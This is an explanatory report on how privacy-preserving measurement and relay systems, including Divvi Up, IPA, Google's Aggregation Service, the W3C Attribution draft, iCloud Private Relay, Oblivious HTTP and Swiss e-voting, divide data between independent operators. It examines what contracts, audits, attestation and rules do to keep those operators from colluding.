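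There is also little sign of other organisations offering to run DAP servers for the public. Engineers from Apple and Cloudflare have worked on the protocol, and ISRG publishes its aggregator software, Janus, so that others can run it. But in July 2026 Jones and Geoghegan were still hoping that aggregators besides Divvi Up would emerge. Corrigan-Gibbs proposed in 2020 that Mozilla act as the second server for somebody else. Mozilla has the experience to do so, but doesn't seem to have taken on that role. It partnered with Divvi Up again for an experiment in measuring advertising, as Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* explains.

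## How were helper parties chosen for private advertising measurement?

Advertisers want to know how many people who saw an advert on one website later bought something on another. Browser makers and advertising companies have spent years trying to count these purchases without letting anyone track people from site to site.

The established way to measure advertising is to track people across websites. A company puts its code on many sites and gives each browser an identifying number, often stored in a third-party cookie that the company can read on all of them. The resulting record of what each browser's user saw and bought makes it easy to match adverts with purchases. A private system still has to do this matching, and the server operators could learn much more by colluding if they do it than if the browser does.

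### Three helpers approved by the browser maker

In 2022 engineers from Mozilla and Meta proposed a system called Interoperable Private Attribution (IPA). "Attribution" is the industry's word for crediting a purchase to an advert. According to Mozilla's *Privacy Preserving Attribution for Advertising*, the aim was to keep any single website, browser maker or advertiser from learning about users' behaviour. Three organisations, called helper parties, would do the matching by multi-party computation. Taubeneck, Thomson and colleagues (2022), in *IPA End to End Protocol*, describe a process that works roughly like this:

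1. The browser creates a random number, called a match key, which it never shows to a website.
2. When a news site displays an advert, it asks for the match key. The browser splits the key into three shares, encrypts each for a different helper and gives the encrypted shares to the site. The site stores them with a label for the advertising campaign.
3. If the user later buys shoes, the shop asks for the match key too. The browser splits and encrypts it afresh, so the two sites can't tell from their shares that they had the same visitor.
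4. A company working for the shop gathers both sites' records and sends them to the helpers. The helpers find equal match keys without reading them, add up the purchases for each campaign and add noise to the totals.

In the original version, a website with many logged-in users could also give all of a person's devices the same match key. The engineers dropped this option in spring 2023 after discovering that a malicious site could use it to attack users' privacy.

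Rebuilding a match key takes all three of the browser's shares, but the helpers' computation is private only if at least two of the three helpers are honest. The same condition applied to the Estonian industry survey. The protocol would detect one cheating helper, but two colluding helpers could leak the data unnoticed. They could then recognise the same browser in records from different sites, which is the tracking that IPA was supposed to replace.

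The companies that make browsers and phone operating systems would choose the helpers. Ben Savage of Meta, posting on GitHub as benjaminsavage (2022), described three distinct companies that the browser maker trusted not to collude, at most one of which would be malicious. Taubeneck and colleagues wanted the helpers to be in jurisdictions unlikely to work together, to guard against governments that might compel more than one. Jain and Savage similarly told Chrome's developers that the helpers must not "collude or be collectively coerced".

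Taubeneck (2022) said that who these companies would be was more a policy question than a technical one, and imagined a handful of networks made up of organisations like ISRG. The next day, in *What parties will participate in helper party networks?*, Taubeneck (2022) passed on suggestions that Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers for websites, might be interested, and that cloud companies in general might be too, since one participant doubted they would turn down the business. ISRG and Cloudflare are both based in California, so a network that included both would not have met the condition about jurisdictions.

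Taubeneck had heard the view that the design should assume advertisers and publishers were colluding, and thought they were unlikely to run helpers. In the Danish auction, the sugar company and the growers could each run a server because the growers had a reason to keep their bids from the company. Publishers and advertisers also have opposing interests, since they disagree about what an advert is worth, but both could profit from knowing more about the reader. Readers had no association to run a server on their behalf, unless the browser maker counted as one.

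Mozilla considered running a helper but decided against it. Martin Thomson, a Mozilla engineer, explained why in *Early design review request* (2023), the record of a review by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Mozilla wanted a group of browser makers to approve and oversee the helpers, modeled on the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on rules for web certificates. A browser maker that also ran a helper would be overseeing itself, which Thomson expected to cause "some fairly gnarly conflicts of interest".

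Shivan Kaul, another participant in the review, thought browser makers would have a strong incentive to run a helper anyway, because collusion between any two helpers would be disastrous for their users. Kaul also worried that smaller browser makers could not afford such a system. Thomson replied that websites would pay for it, but that would make the helpers' customers the companies with the most to gain from the data.

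Kaul disliked the certificate model too, arguing that certificates at least make users' connections more secure. Under IPA, Kaul said, users would have to trust central servers they couldn't audit, for the benefit of advertisers. Thomson conceded that users would benefit only indirectly, through websites funded by advertising.

Nobody seems to have settled who the helpers would be. IMDA, Singapore's communications and media regulator, tested a similar system but assumed that its three helpers did not collude and that suitable governance would be in place. In February 2024, W3C's reviewers closed their review of IPA because its designers expected to merge it with proposals from Apple and Google.

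### Google's hired coordinator

Google had meanwhile deployed its own system. Chrome matched adverts with purchases on the user's device and sent encrypted reports to the advertising company. To get totals from them, the company had to use Aggregation Service, a program that decrypted the reports, summed them and added noise. The program ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a public cloud, so the company could not read individual reports or alter the program.

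Two organisations called coordinators each held part of the decryption key and released it only to an approved version of the program. Each also kept a full record of which reports the program had counted, so that an advertising company couldn't single out one person by reusing reports.

A single coordinator would have been simpler, and one participant in a discussion of such systems argued that even this was safer than giving one organisation all the data. Taubeneck (2022) agreed, but thought the gain was very small because a company collecting reports might collude with the coordinator.

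Google ran one coordinator and hired Accenture, a consulting and technology company, to run the other on Amazon's cloud. Accenture started full operation on 25 September 2023 (Accenture, 2023). Google's *Validating the security of the Aggregation Service* says Accenture was chosen for its strong record as an independent service provider to many companies and its expertise in operations and security. Accenture agreed to follow policies that gave Google no access to the keys or the record of counted reports beyond ordinary use of the service.

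These reasons suggest that Accenture could run a secure server, but they are weaker evidence that it would refuse an improper request from Google, which was paying it. Google also sells advertising, and if its advertising business collected encrypted reports through this system, Google would have had the reports and one part of the key. It would then have needed only Accenture's part to read them. Google had also developed the coordinators' software, though it published the code and paid a security firm to review it. Accenture did have other clients who might have left if it had helped Google cheat, much as ISRG depends on the trust of browser makers.

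The noise would not have protected users from the two coordinators, because Google's program added it only after decrypting the reports. The phones in the pandemic system had added noise before splitting their answers. Google also let advertising companies choose an ε as high as 64, to allow experiments. At that value, the mathematical guarantee allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 6 × 10²⁷, so the guarantee gives almost no protection.

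Accenture's appointment did not cover Google's own cloud, where Google began testing the service before it had announced an independent coordinator. A later status page, Google's *Aggregation Service*, marks the position as filled by an "independent party" but doesn't name it. Users had more reason to want a name here than on Amazon's cloud, because Google owned the machines as well as running a coordinator. Outsiders could not check for themselves whether an unnamed company had other business with Google, or which country's courts could give it orders. (Google also proposed moving the coordinators' services onto a single cloud.)

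The system ended for commercial reasons. Google had planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome but kept them, so advertising companies could go on tracking people there. In October 2025, Chavez (2025) announced in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* that Google would retire most of its private advertising tools, citing low adoption. Google (2025) listed Aggregation Service among the products to remove. Lin (2025) told developers in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* that the server-side totals would stop by late December. If Google kept to that schedule, Accenture's coordinator was in full operation for a little over two years.

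Adoption was low even though Lin also reported that about 20% of page loads in Chrome used the browser's half of the system. Lin attributed the 20% figure to a few advertising companies whose code appears on a very large number of sites. The figure was still 19.7% in June 2026, almost six months after the totals were due to stop, so it doesn't measure how many companies had relied on the coordinators.

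### A list of approved services

Employees of Google, Mozilla and Meta now edit a W3C proposal, *Attribution Level 1* (2026), whose latest draft is dated 10 September. Google's engineers have announced a prototype for Chrome, but Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* gives no release date.

In this design, a news site that shows an advert has the browser save a record of it with a campaign number, say 3. When the user buys shoes, the shop requests a report from the browser. If the browser finds a matching advert, it makes a row of zeros with a 1 in position 3, much as Firefox does to count visits. If there is no match, the row contains only zeros. In both cases, the browser gives the shop an encrypted share of the row for each of two servers, so the shop can't tell whether there was a match. The shop collects reports from many customers and submits them to the two servers, which add them up using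 the Distributed Aggregation Protocol.

Users depend less on the operators here than they would have under IPA. The reports stay private as long as either operator is honest, whereas IPA needed two honest helpers out of three. Collusion would also reveal less, because the servers never receive a key that links a person's visits to different sites. Two colluding operators would learn only which campaigns the browser credited with a purchase. That could still be sensitive if the shop colluded with them, since it may know the customer's name.

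The browser would come with a list of services that its maker trusts, and the shop would choose one and reach an agreement with it. Each service is a complete pair of servers, so a shop can't swap one of the operators for another it prefers. The first draft, which Mozilla and Meta employees edited in 2025, already included such a list. The abstract of W3C's March 2026 draft still described the list, and the abstract of the September draft leaves it out, but browsers would still need one.

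W3C sets rules for what a service must do but hardly any for who may run it. A service must never accept the same report twice. It should also add enough noise to the total and check that there are enough reports. The operators must be "independent", but W3C doesn't define the word or require them to have different owners or be in different countries. W3C advises browser makers to consider carefully whether an operator is trustworthy. It also suggests that they could set up approval programmes like those they have for certificate authorities, but treats this as outside the scope of the specification.

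W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which reviews new web designs, objected in August 2026 that the privacy guarantee depends on governance that the draft leaves out. In W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026), Thomson agreed but argued that web certificates have the same limitation and that W3C is not set up to do governance work. At a meeting in October, one of the reviewers countered that web certificates have substantial governance, which the new services lack.

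The comparison with certificates has another weakness. A certificate issued to the wrong person is a signed file that anyone who finds it can show to browser makers, who can then stop trusting the authority that issued it. Two operators who pool their shares may leave no such evidence, so browser makers would have to rely much more on checking operators in advance. W3C hasn't specified what they should check.

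### Objections to browser makers' power

Parts of the advertising industry are more worried about the browser makers than about the operators. 51Degrees (2022), a data company with customers in advertising, formally objected to the charter of the W3C group that was to develop the standard, arguing that it would give browser makers "significant control" over advertising services. W3C overruled the formal objections, according to Digiday's *Fears of Big Tech bias underpin debates around W3C’s Attribution API*. Critics also told Digiday that the process favours large companies because taking part requires so many hours.

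James Rosewell, a co-founder of the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, calls the proposal "the Zombie Sandbox", according to MediaCat UK's *(Re)enter Sandbox*. He argues that it could concentrate influence over measurement among browser makers. Other critics point out that keeping the data in the browser stops independent agencies from checking the big platforms' claims about their own adverts. These critics have commercial interests too, since many of their businesses depend on data that the browser would no longer release. But Google would make the browser, sell the adverts and approve the services that measure them.

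Supporters of the standard replied in Digiday's *W3C Attribution API prompts debate over the future of web measurement*. Aram Zucker-Scharff of The Washington Post, who co-chairs the W3C group, said that the group does everything in public and that the work began before Google's Privacy Sandbox. Scott Messer, an industry consultant, said it "might be a stretch" to claim that the proposal mainly benefits the largest platforms. Neither reply addresses the list of approved services. Outsiders can argue about the specification in open meetings, but each browser maker would choose its own services, and the specification doesn't require it to explain why it accepted or rejected a service.

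A member of the Technical Architecture Group made a stronger argument for going ahead. Chrome still allows third-party cookies, so if Safari and Firefox offer advertisers no way to measure anything, websites may tell visitors to switch to Chrome, where companies can track them much more closely.

### Firefox's experiment and the question of consent

Two years earlier, Firefox 128, released in July 2024, had included a prototype of this kind of system called Privacy-Preserving Attribution, which Mozilla had built to inform W3C's work. The browser would keep a record of adverts, match them with purchases or other actions, and send encrypted reports to an aggregation service. ISRG was Mozilla's partner, and Mozilla apparently intended to run the other server itself, as it does for telemetry. This is in tension with Thomson's earlier argument against browser makers running helpers, but the stakes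 were low because Mozilla meant to try the feature on only two of its own websites.

Mozilla shipped the feature in an ordinary software update and turned it on by default. In September 2024 the European privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority, according to The Record's *Data privacy watchdog files complaint against Mozilla for new ad tracking feature*. noyb acknowledged that the feature was less invasive than most cookie tracking, but objected that Mozilla had not consulted users and argued that the feature interfered with their rights under EU data protection law. Felix Mikolasch, a lawyer at noyb, called it "a new, additional means of tracking users".

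Mozilla replied that its cryptography prevented everyone, including Mozilla, from identifying individuals or their browsing activity, and that users could easily turn the feature off. But noyb was also asking whether Mozilla could enlist people's browsers in measuring adverts without their agreement, and the answer to that did not depend on whether the two operators were honest.

No operator had the chance to misbehave. The Record wrote that Mozilla had begun using the feature in July, but Mozilla says it never activated it. Its stated reason for removing the code is that the experiment had fallen so far behind schedule that the results would no longer have helped W3C, and it doesn't mention the complaint.

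In earlier projects, Boston's employers chose whether to submit their payroll figures, and Americans had to opt in before their phones reported on exposure warnings. The Estonian students had no choice. The regulator decided that the study needed no permission, but that doesn't show whether the students would have agreed.

The current W3C draft requires browsers to let users turn attribution off. A browser with attribution off still gives the shop an encrypted report, containing only zeros, so the shop can't refuse to serve people who opt out. This protects people who know about the setting.

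W3C also argues for enabling attribution for everyone. The servers add the same amount of noise to a total however many people take part, so the results become more accurate as more people join, without reducing anyone's privacy. With the draft's default settings and the type of noise it assumes, the typical error in a count is about 3, or 0.3% for a campaign that led to 1,000 purchases. If only a tenth of users agreed to take part, the shop would see about 100 purchases, with an error of 3%, which is probably still good enough. But a small shop with 50 purchases would see about five, with the same typical error of 3, so asking for consent would affect small advertisers the most.

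That drawback has to be weighed against a benefit to users that even W3C calls indirect. MediaCat UK quotes Thomson as saying that the system would be "a win" even if only a few businesses gave up tracking because of it. If the rest keep tracking, users will be subject to both the new measurement and the old tracking, as Mikolasch feared.

The Technical Architecture Group objected that turning the system on by default would not meet the consent expectations in W3C's privacy principles. Thomson answered that the draft leaves the default to browser makers, and that the principles treat this kind of secondary use of data as contested. In late November 2026 the group was still working on its response.

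## What do two-hop relay services split between operators?

A device reveals its internet (IP) address to every server it connects to, so websites and advertisers can track people even without cookies. Two-hop relay services hide the address by sending each request through two servers run by different operators. The first operator can see who is making the request, and the second can see what they are requesting.

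Each operator's part of the information is readable on its own, unlike a secret share. The sensitive fact is the link between the two parts. The RFC Editor's guide to partitioning describes the aim as separating "who someone is from what they do". An ordinary virtual private network (VPN) hides the user's address from websites, but it doesn't achieve this separation because the VPN company sees both the address and the sites.

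### Apple's iCloud Private Relay

Apple introduced iCloud Private Relay in 2021 for iCloud+ subscribers. It carries all browsing in Safari and any unencrypted web traffic from other apps. Apple operates the first hop, according to *iCloud Private Relay* (Pauly, Wood and Iyengar, 2023), a talk by employees of Apple, Cloudflare and Fastly. Several content delivery networks, which deliver websites from servers around the world, operate the second.

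Suppose a subscriber in San Jose opens a furniture shop's website. Apple's *iCloud Private Relay Overview* (2021) describes roughly these steps:

1. The phone proves to an Apple server that it is a genuine device with a valid account. It receives one-time tokens, which it will use to get access to each hop.
2. The phone connects to the first hop, which sees its IP address. The first hop works out the phone's rough location and sends it back as a code for an area of about 800 square kilometres.
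3. Through this connection, the phone opens a second encrypted connection to the second hop. It sends the shop's name and the location code, or leaves out the code if the user prefers to reveal only a country and time zone. The first hop carries these messages but can't read them.
4. The second hop decrypts the shop's name, picks one of its own IP addresses for that area and connects to the shop. The shop sees this address instead of the phone's.

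If the shop's website uses encryption, as most do, the second hop learns the shop's name but not which sofa the user looked at.

The tokens could easily have undone this separation, because Apple can see which account requests them. If Apple could also recognise a token later, the second hop's operator could show Apple the token and ask whose it was. Apple prevents this with blind signatures, which let a server sign a token without seeing it.

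In an example with small numbers, the server works modulo 33 and has a public exponent of 3 and a secret exponent of 7. Raising a number to the third power and then to the seventh gives back the original number.

The phone needs a signature on the token 4. Each result here is the remainder after dividing by 33. The phone picks a random number, 8, to hide the token. It cubes 8 to get 17, multiplies that by 4 to get 2, and sends the 2 to the server. The server raises 2 to the seventh power and returns 29. The phone then divides 29 by 8 to get the signature, 16, because 16 × 8 is 128, which leaves a remainder of 29.

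The signature on the token is 16. Either hop can check it with the public exponent, since 16 cubed leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by the modulus. The server handled only 2 and 29, so it can't link the token 4 to the account that received it. Real keys are hundreds of digits long.

Apple still has a lot of control over both hops. According to Pauly and colleagues, an iCloud server sends each phone the public keys for both hops in one signed bundle. This is meant to give everyone the same keys, because an operator could recognise a user by a unique key. It also means that Apple vouches for the second hop, much as it vouched for both aggregators in the pandemic system. Apple could in principle send a phone false details for the second hop and run both hops itself, as Mozilla could with Firefox's two aggregators.

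### What Apple has published about separation

Apple's support page *About iCloud Private Relay* promises that "no single party — not even Apple" can see both who a user is and which sites they visit. This promise does not cover parties working together. GFW Report's *Reflections on Apple's iCloud Private Relay* points out that nothing technical stops Apple and its partners from jointly identifying somebody they think is misusing the service.

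They would need records to do this afterwards. Apple's overview says the service logs no unique identifiers. It keeps performance figures, the network and region of an IP address, and the rate at which tokens pass the check. When a phone asks for tokens, Apple also logs the iCloud account, the software version and the time, but says nobody can match these with connections.

If both operators follow this policy, they will have little to combine later. The overview doesn't name the partners or say how long the operators keep the logs, what contracts bind the partners, or whether anyone audits them. Apple seems to have published little more since, because *iCloud Private Relay and the shrinking horizon of network forensics* (2026) still calls the 2021 overview the most complete technical reference.

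*Towards a Tectonic Traffic Shift* (2022), an outside study, identified the second hop's operators as Akamai, Cloudflare and Fastly. It found that most of the first hop's addresses were in an Akamai network that also contained second-hop servers.

This may not contradict Apple's claim to operate the first hop. The overview says specifically that Apple operates the first hop's "software", and Akamai says that it provides infrastructure for Private Relay. Apple probably runs its own software on Akamai's machines in many places. Akamai would then provide hardware for the first hop and also be an operator of the second.

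*Investigating Traffic Analysis Attacks on Apple iCloud Private Relay* describes a 2023 experiment in which Zohaib, Sheffey and Houmansadr made a laptop use a first-hop server in Akamai's network for two days. Cloudflare ran the second hop most of the time, but for about three hours both hops were in Akamai's networks. The researchers chose the first server themselves, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it happens to ordinary users.

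### Linking the hops without collusion

Someone who can watch both ends of the route may be able to link a user to a website without the operators' help. Encryption hides the contents of the data packets that make up a web page, but their sizes and the pauses between them are much the same on both sides of the two hops.

To test this, Zohaib and colleagues put 100 modified web pages on five servers and visited them through Private Relay. They recorded the traffic at the laptop and at the server, then trained a neural network to match the two sets of recordings. With 350 packets to compare, it found all the true matches while wrongly matching 1 in 1,000 unrelated pairs. With 100 packets, it found 97%. It did worse on Tor, a volunteer-run network that sends traffic through at least three hops in fixed-size packets, finding 80% of matches with 350 packets and 60% with 100.

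Even with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, someone comparing one user's connection with 100,000 others on a busy network would get about 100 false matches along with the true one. But watching the same user repeatedly would narrow these down, and the operators of the hops could also use timing to match their own records.

The researchers also tried to guess which site a user was visiting from the first side alone. Among 100 sites, their better method was right 99.2% of the time. In a harder test that included thousands of other sites, one method could detect 88% of visits to the 100 sites, with two false alarms per 10,000 other visits. If one visit in 1,000 were to one of the 100 sites, about four in five alarms would be correct.

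These tests used only home pages, with a single tab open and no other browsing, so real traffic would be harder to identify. But Apple or the user's internet provider could try to identify it without help from the second hop's operator, because both see the traffic between the phone and the first hop.

Zohaib and colleagues also simulated routes between 200 networks in 20 countries and 200 popular websites. On 36.8% of the routes, at least one company's network could observe both ends. Akamai's networks accounted for many of these, partly because the simulation let Akamai appear at both hops. The figure counts possible routes and doesn't measure how much real browsing was exposed.

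Sending extra data or delaying packets would disguise the pattern, but the RFC Editor's guide says such defences can add a lot of overhead, so operators don't typically use them.

The browser can also expose a user's real IP address, even when both operators are honest. In 2026 TechSpot reported that security researchers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk had found three features of WebKit, the software underlying Safari, that bypass Private Relay and could let a website learn the address.

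### Oblivious HTTP

Private Relay suits ordinary browsing, where a phone stays connected to a website for a while. Its second hop keeps the same IP address for a whole browsing session, so the website can link several requests to one visitor. Oblivious HTTP is an internet standard that lets apps send separate requests without the recipient being able to link them to each other or to the user.

Thomson and Wood, in *Oblivious HTTP*, divide the work between a client, a relay, a gateway and a target. Suppose a browser wants to ask a safety service whether a web address is fraudulent:

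1. The browser, which is the client, gets the gateway's public key and encrypts its question with it.
2. It sends the encrypted question to the relay. The relay sees the browser's IP address but can't read the question.
3. The relay removes anything that might identify the browser and forwards the question to the gateway. Each relay address leads to only one gateway, so nobody can use it to send messages anywhere they like.
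4. The gateway decrypts the question and passes it to the target, the server that knows the answer.
5. The gateway encrypts the answer for the browser and sends it back through the relay.

The browser encrypts each request separately, so the gateway can't link two requests to the same browser unless their contents reveal the connection. The browser also has to use the same gateway key as many other browsers, since a unique key would identify it.

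The relay and gateway need different operators. The gateway and target should usually share one, because a gateway run by someone else could read the questions and change the answers.

The gateway sees every question in full, whereas the second hop in Private Relay normally sees only the name of a website. If a question contains a name, an email address or a login, the gateway can identify the sender without information from the relay.

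### Who runs the relays

Private Relay uses an earlier version of the same idea to look up internet addresses. When an app needs a website's IP address, the phone encrypts the query and sends it through Apple's first hop to a separate lookup server. Akamai runs one such lookup service for Private Relay. According to Pauly and colleagues, the hops can also act as Oblivious HTTP relays for approved gateways.

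Browser makers have hired outside companies to run relays for their own services. In 2023 Mozilla announced a partnership with Divvi Up and said that Fastly would run an Oblivious HTTP relay for Firefox. If a browser sends its Divvi Up reports through a relay, ISRG's Divvi Up server doesn't see the browser's IP address. In 2024 Google arranged for Fastly to run a relay for Chrome's checks on dangerous websites. Fastly sees the browser's IP address, while Google sees a shortened code derived from the web address.

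Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. An outside company runs the relay, and Apple runs the servers that process the requests. People often put names and personal details in their requests, so a relay alone would be weak protection. Apple also uses hardware and software meant to stop its own staff from reading the requests.

In all these cases, the company that makes the browser or phone chooses the other operator. Bertola (2022), in *Possible IAB Adoption of draft-kpw-iab-privacy-partitioning*, criticised this arrangement while the guide to partitioning was still a draft. Kühlewind had argued that a user might have a contract with the relay's operator, for example if their internet provider ran it. Bertola replied that in existing services the two operators have a contract with each other, and the user has no control over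 where the traffic goes. Bertola worked for Open-Xchange, which sells software to internet providers, and those providers lose sight of their customers' traffic when a relay carries it. Bertola's description nevertheless fits the services above.

The service's owner usually pays the other operator too. Apple sells Private Relay as part of a subscription, and its partners sell network services, so Apple presumably pays them. Those payments would raise the same doubt as Google's payments to Accenture. The terms don't seem to be public.

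The two operators often also have to cooperate for ordinary reasons. Thomson and Wood note that a gateway might mistake the many requests a relay sends for an attack, so its operator may need to agree with the relay on how many to accept. Blocking an abusive user can also require cooperation, because the relay knows which address to block but may be unable to recognise abusive requests without help from the gateway or the target. The information they exchange about abuse can help identify the user, even if the exchange is honest.

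A relay also hides people better when it has more users, because each request could have come from any of them. The RFC Editor's guide warns that this favours a few large operators. Apple, Mozilla and Google already all use Fastly in their services.

### Google's IP Protection

Google proposed IP Protection, a two-hop service for Chrome. It would have covered only connections to third parties that might use IP addresses to track people across websites. Google planned to run the first hop and have an outside content delivery network run the second.

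A company that runs the first hop and also receives the request can see both ends of the route and try to match them by timing, even if an independent company runs the second hop. Apple is in this position mainly when people visit its own websites. Google's advertising and analytics code runs on a huge number of other companies' sites, so Google would often have been in this position if IP Protection had covered that traffic.

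In 2025 Google still planned to introduce IP Protection in Chrome's Incognito mode in the third quarter, according to TechRadar's *Google Privacy Sandbox is no more*. In October, Chavez announced that Google was retiring it along with its tools for measuring advertising. Google gave low adoption as the reason for retiring the whole group, but that makes more sense for tools that websites had to adopt than for IP Protection, which Chrome itself would have applied to its users' traffic.

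### How relays differ from secret sharing

A relay can forward any request and return an individual response, and it costs much less to run than servers that hold secret shares, which can usually produce only a limited kind of result, such as a total. Thomson and Wood describe Oblivious HTTP as simpler and cheaper than *Prio* but with weaker guarantees, and suggest it for some "moderately sensitive" telemetry.

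The two methods also differ in how long users must trust the operators. Servers that add up secret shares must store some data until they finish the total, and if both keep the individual shares, they can combine them years later. A relay doesn't need to keep a request after returning the answer. If neither operator kept records, a court order to both could make them start recording new requests, but it couldn't link last month's requests to the people who sent them.

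But if the operators do keep records, linking them can be very easy. An Oblivious HTTP relay forwards the encrypted message unchanged, so both operators see the same bytes. Thomson and Wood even suggest that a gateway store part of the message, a unique value from each recent request, so that it can reject copies. If the relay logged the same value next to each IP address, the operators could identify the sender of every request by comparing their lists.

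A relay that stores whole messages creates a longer-lasting danger, because Oblivious HTTP encrypts requests with a key that the gateway may use for some time. Anyone who later steals the gateway's private key can read any requests they stored while that key was in use, and the relay's operator would also know which address sent each one. Thomson and Wood therefore recommend that gateways regularly replace their keys and delete the old ones, after which the stored messages are much less useful.

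## What held the operators to their promises?

People who use a relay can't see whether its operators keep records, just as Firefox users can't see whether ISRG copies its shares. They have to rely on contracts, audits, published code, the operators' reputations or the law. Most of these can punish collusion once somebody discovers it, but don't make it harder to carry out or easier to discover.

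### Contracts and who can enforce them

Advertising companies that used Google's Aggregation Service had to accept Google's *Coordinator Service Additional Terms of Service* (2024). They agreed, among other things, not to repeat requests for the same reports or track individual users. The terms make the coordinators, which each held part of the decryption key, third-party beneficiaries, so they can enforce parts of the contract without having signed it. If an advertising company had sued Accenture over a fault in the service, Accenture could have relied on the same limits on liability as Google.

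The clause protects the coordinators from their customers. The people whose browsing the reports described are neither parties to the terms nor beneficiaries of them. If Google and Accenture had combined their parts of the key, those people would probably have had no claim under the contract and would have had to rely on privacy law.

The advertising companies had little to enforce either, because the terms contain no promise that the coordinators will remain separate. The terms don't require two coordinators, since they define a coordinator as "one or more entities". Outside the UK and the European Economic Area, Google also disclaimed all warranties as far as the law allowed.

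The contract between Google and Accenture mattered more, but it doesn't seem to be public. Accenture promised to give Google no special access to the keys. If it had broken that promise, Google would probably have been the only party able to sue for breach of contract, but Google was also the party most likely to have asked for the access.

In other projects, enforceable promises went to those who could have refused to hand over data. Some of Boston's employers obtained non-disclosure agreements from BU and the Council. The Estonian hosts promised the Ministry of Education that they would not collude, but the students in the ministry's records had no contract with anyone. The Americans whose phones reported exposure warnings apparently had no contract either, although each participating state had one with MITRE.

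Even someone with the right to sue has to prove that the operators broke their promise, which means showing that two organisations privately exchanged data. A fixed penalty would remove only the need to prove a financial loss.

### What the auditors tested

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the Aggregation Service and the coordinators' software. Bakos Lang, Pope and colleagues report in *Privacy Sandbox Aggregation Service and Coordinator* (2024) that seven consultants spent 82 person-days on the review between December 2022 and January 2023. The consultants reviewed the design, cryptography and source code. They also tried to break in, acting as an outside attacker or a dishonest advertising company.

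In one test, they built altered versions of the program that added up the reports, but these versions couldn't get the decryption key. In another, they obtained an access token by simulating a forged request, but the token gave access to only a few resources and no keys.

The consultants found nine problems and rated one as high risk, five as low risk and three as informational. The high-risk problem was a missing check on the integrity of a public key, which was also a weak point in the Boston study. Google fixed this problem and five others, and accepted the risk from the remaining three.

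Bakos Lang and colleagues note that the two coordinators and an advertising company could collude to decrypt individual reports, but call this "highly unlikely" without giving reasons. They couldn't have examined how Accenture's staff handled the keys, because Accenture started running its coordinator eight months after the main tests ended. A later audit could have done so, and could have checked whether one coordinator was able to get the other's part of the key without help. But no test can show whether two organisations will later agree to exchange their parts.

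The audit also left out the possibility that Amazon, whose cloud hosted the system, would abuse its position. In its design documents, Google treated Amazon as trustworthy because Amazon had strong incentives to honour its terms of service.

Audits are better at finding leaks that need no collusion. NCC Group (2025) examined Private AI Compute, Google's service for processing AI requests, and found that timing differences in a relay might expose a particular user under certain conditions. It rated the problem hard to exploit, but an honest operator would still want to know about it.

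### Published code and what a server runs

Accenture promised to run the published version of the coordinator software, and ISRG publishes its aggregator software too. Anyone can read the code to see what it does with a key or a share. But an operator could alter its copy before running it, or run the published version and copy the database with another program.

Reproducible builds solve part of this problem. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. They can compare files by their hashes, short codes that change if any part of the file changes. A matching hash shows that a file came from the published source, but not that the operator's server is running that file.

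A TEE can supply this missing evidence through attestation, in which the hardware vouches for the program it has loaded. In Google's system it worked roughly like this:

1. Google built the program that decrypted and added up reports, and the coordinators put its hash on a list of approved versions. An advertising company could build the program from the published source to check that the hash was right.
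2. The advertising company started the program in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The TEE calculated the program's hash and put it in a signed statement.
3. The program sent this statement to both coordinators' systems with a request for the key.
4. Each system compared the hash with the approved ones and released its part of the key only if it found a match.

This check was an obstacle for a dishonest advertising company, as NCC Group's failed attempt shows. It was a much weaker restraint on the coordinators, who maintained the list of accepted hashes. If both coordinators had added the hash of a program that printed individual reports, that program would have passed the check and received the key.

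A TEE in the first coordinator's account created the whole key, split it and sent one encrypted part to the second coordinator. Users therefore depended on that TEE to keep the whole key from the first coordinator's staff. Bakos Lang and colleagues assumed for the audit that Amazon's description of its TEEs was true.

The published accounts of the Boston study, the pandemic system and Divvi Up don't describe attestation of their servers, so contributors apparently had only the operators' word that the servers were running the expected code.

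### Switzerland's written rules

Switzerland's rules for internet voting trials specify in unusual detail what it means to run servers separately. Swiss Post runs the voting system for the cantons that offer it. Voters' devices encrypt their votes. Servers called control components then shuffle the votes so that nobody can tell whose they are, and each does part of the decryption.

An ordinance from the Federal Chancellery (2022), which authorises the trials, requires votes to stay secret even if only one control component in each group works correctly. It has been in force since July 2022. Adamiste (2025), in *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*, checked Swiss Post's compliance with the detailed requirements in its annex, which include these:

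- A person with physical or remote access to one control component may not have access to any other.
- Nobody may get access to a component without another person becoming aware of it.
- The components' hardware, operating systems and monitoring systems should be as distinct as possible.
- Each component must be a physical machine, and they should be on different local networks.

These rules require different people but not different organisations. Swiss Post runs four control components, with a separate team for each. The canton has to run at least one more component that holds part of the decryption key, so Swiss Post can't decrypt the votes alone. The official commentary, the Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (2022), also allows all the components to use the same voting software.

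In September 2025, examiners from the security firm Orange Cyberdefense visited one of the data centres. They found that all six members of the hardware team could access all four of Swiss Post's components. The log for the latest physical work on the machines listed only one name, although two people should have been present.

Swiss Post then gave each component its own rack with a different lock, and put the rack keys in separate safes. The people who work on the machines don't know the safe codes, so somebody else has to let them in. By December the examiners were satisfied that Swiss Post had corrected both problems.

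The examiners learned how many people had keys to the racks because the ordinance gave them a specific rule to check and they went to the data centre. The voting protocol could not have revealed this. Estonia's industry survey, which had one administrator for all three servers, would have failed the same check if anyone had required it. Earlier inspections in Switzerland may have missed the problem, however. Orange Cyberdefense had examined Swiss Post's infrastructure several times since 2022, and its report doesn't establish how long the six employees had had this access.

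The examiners were more lenient about the equipment. The four components use different operating systems, but three run on the same model of server, and one central system monitors all four. Swiss Post argued that more variety would make the system harder to maintain, and the examiners accepted this.

Swiss Post must also publish evidence that it built the voting program from the public source code and installed that version. Either two witnesses from different institutions or a technical procedure must confirm the evidence. Witnesses can partly replace hardware attestation, which requires trust in a chip maker, but they can vouch only for what happened while they were present.

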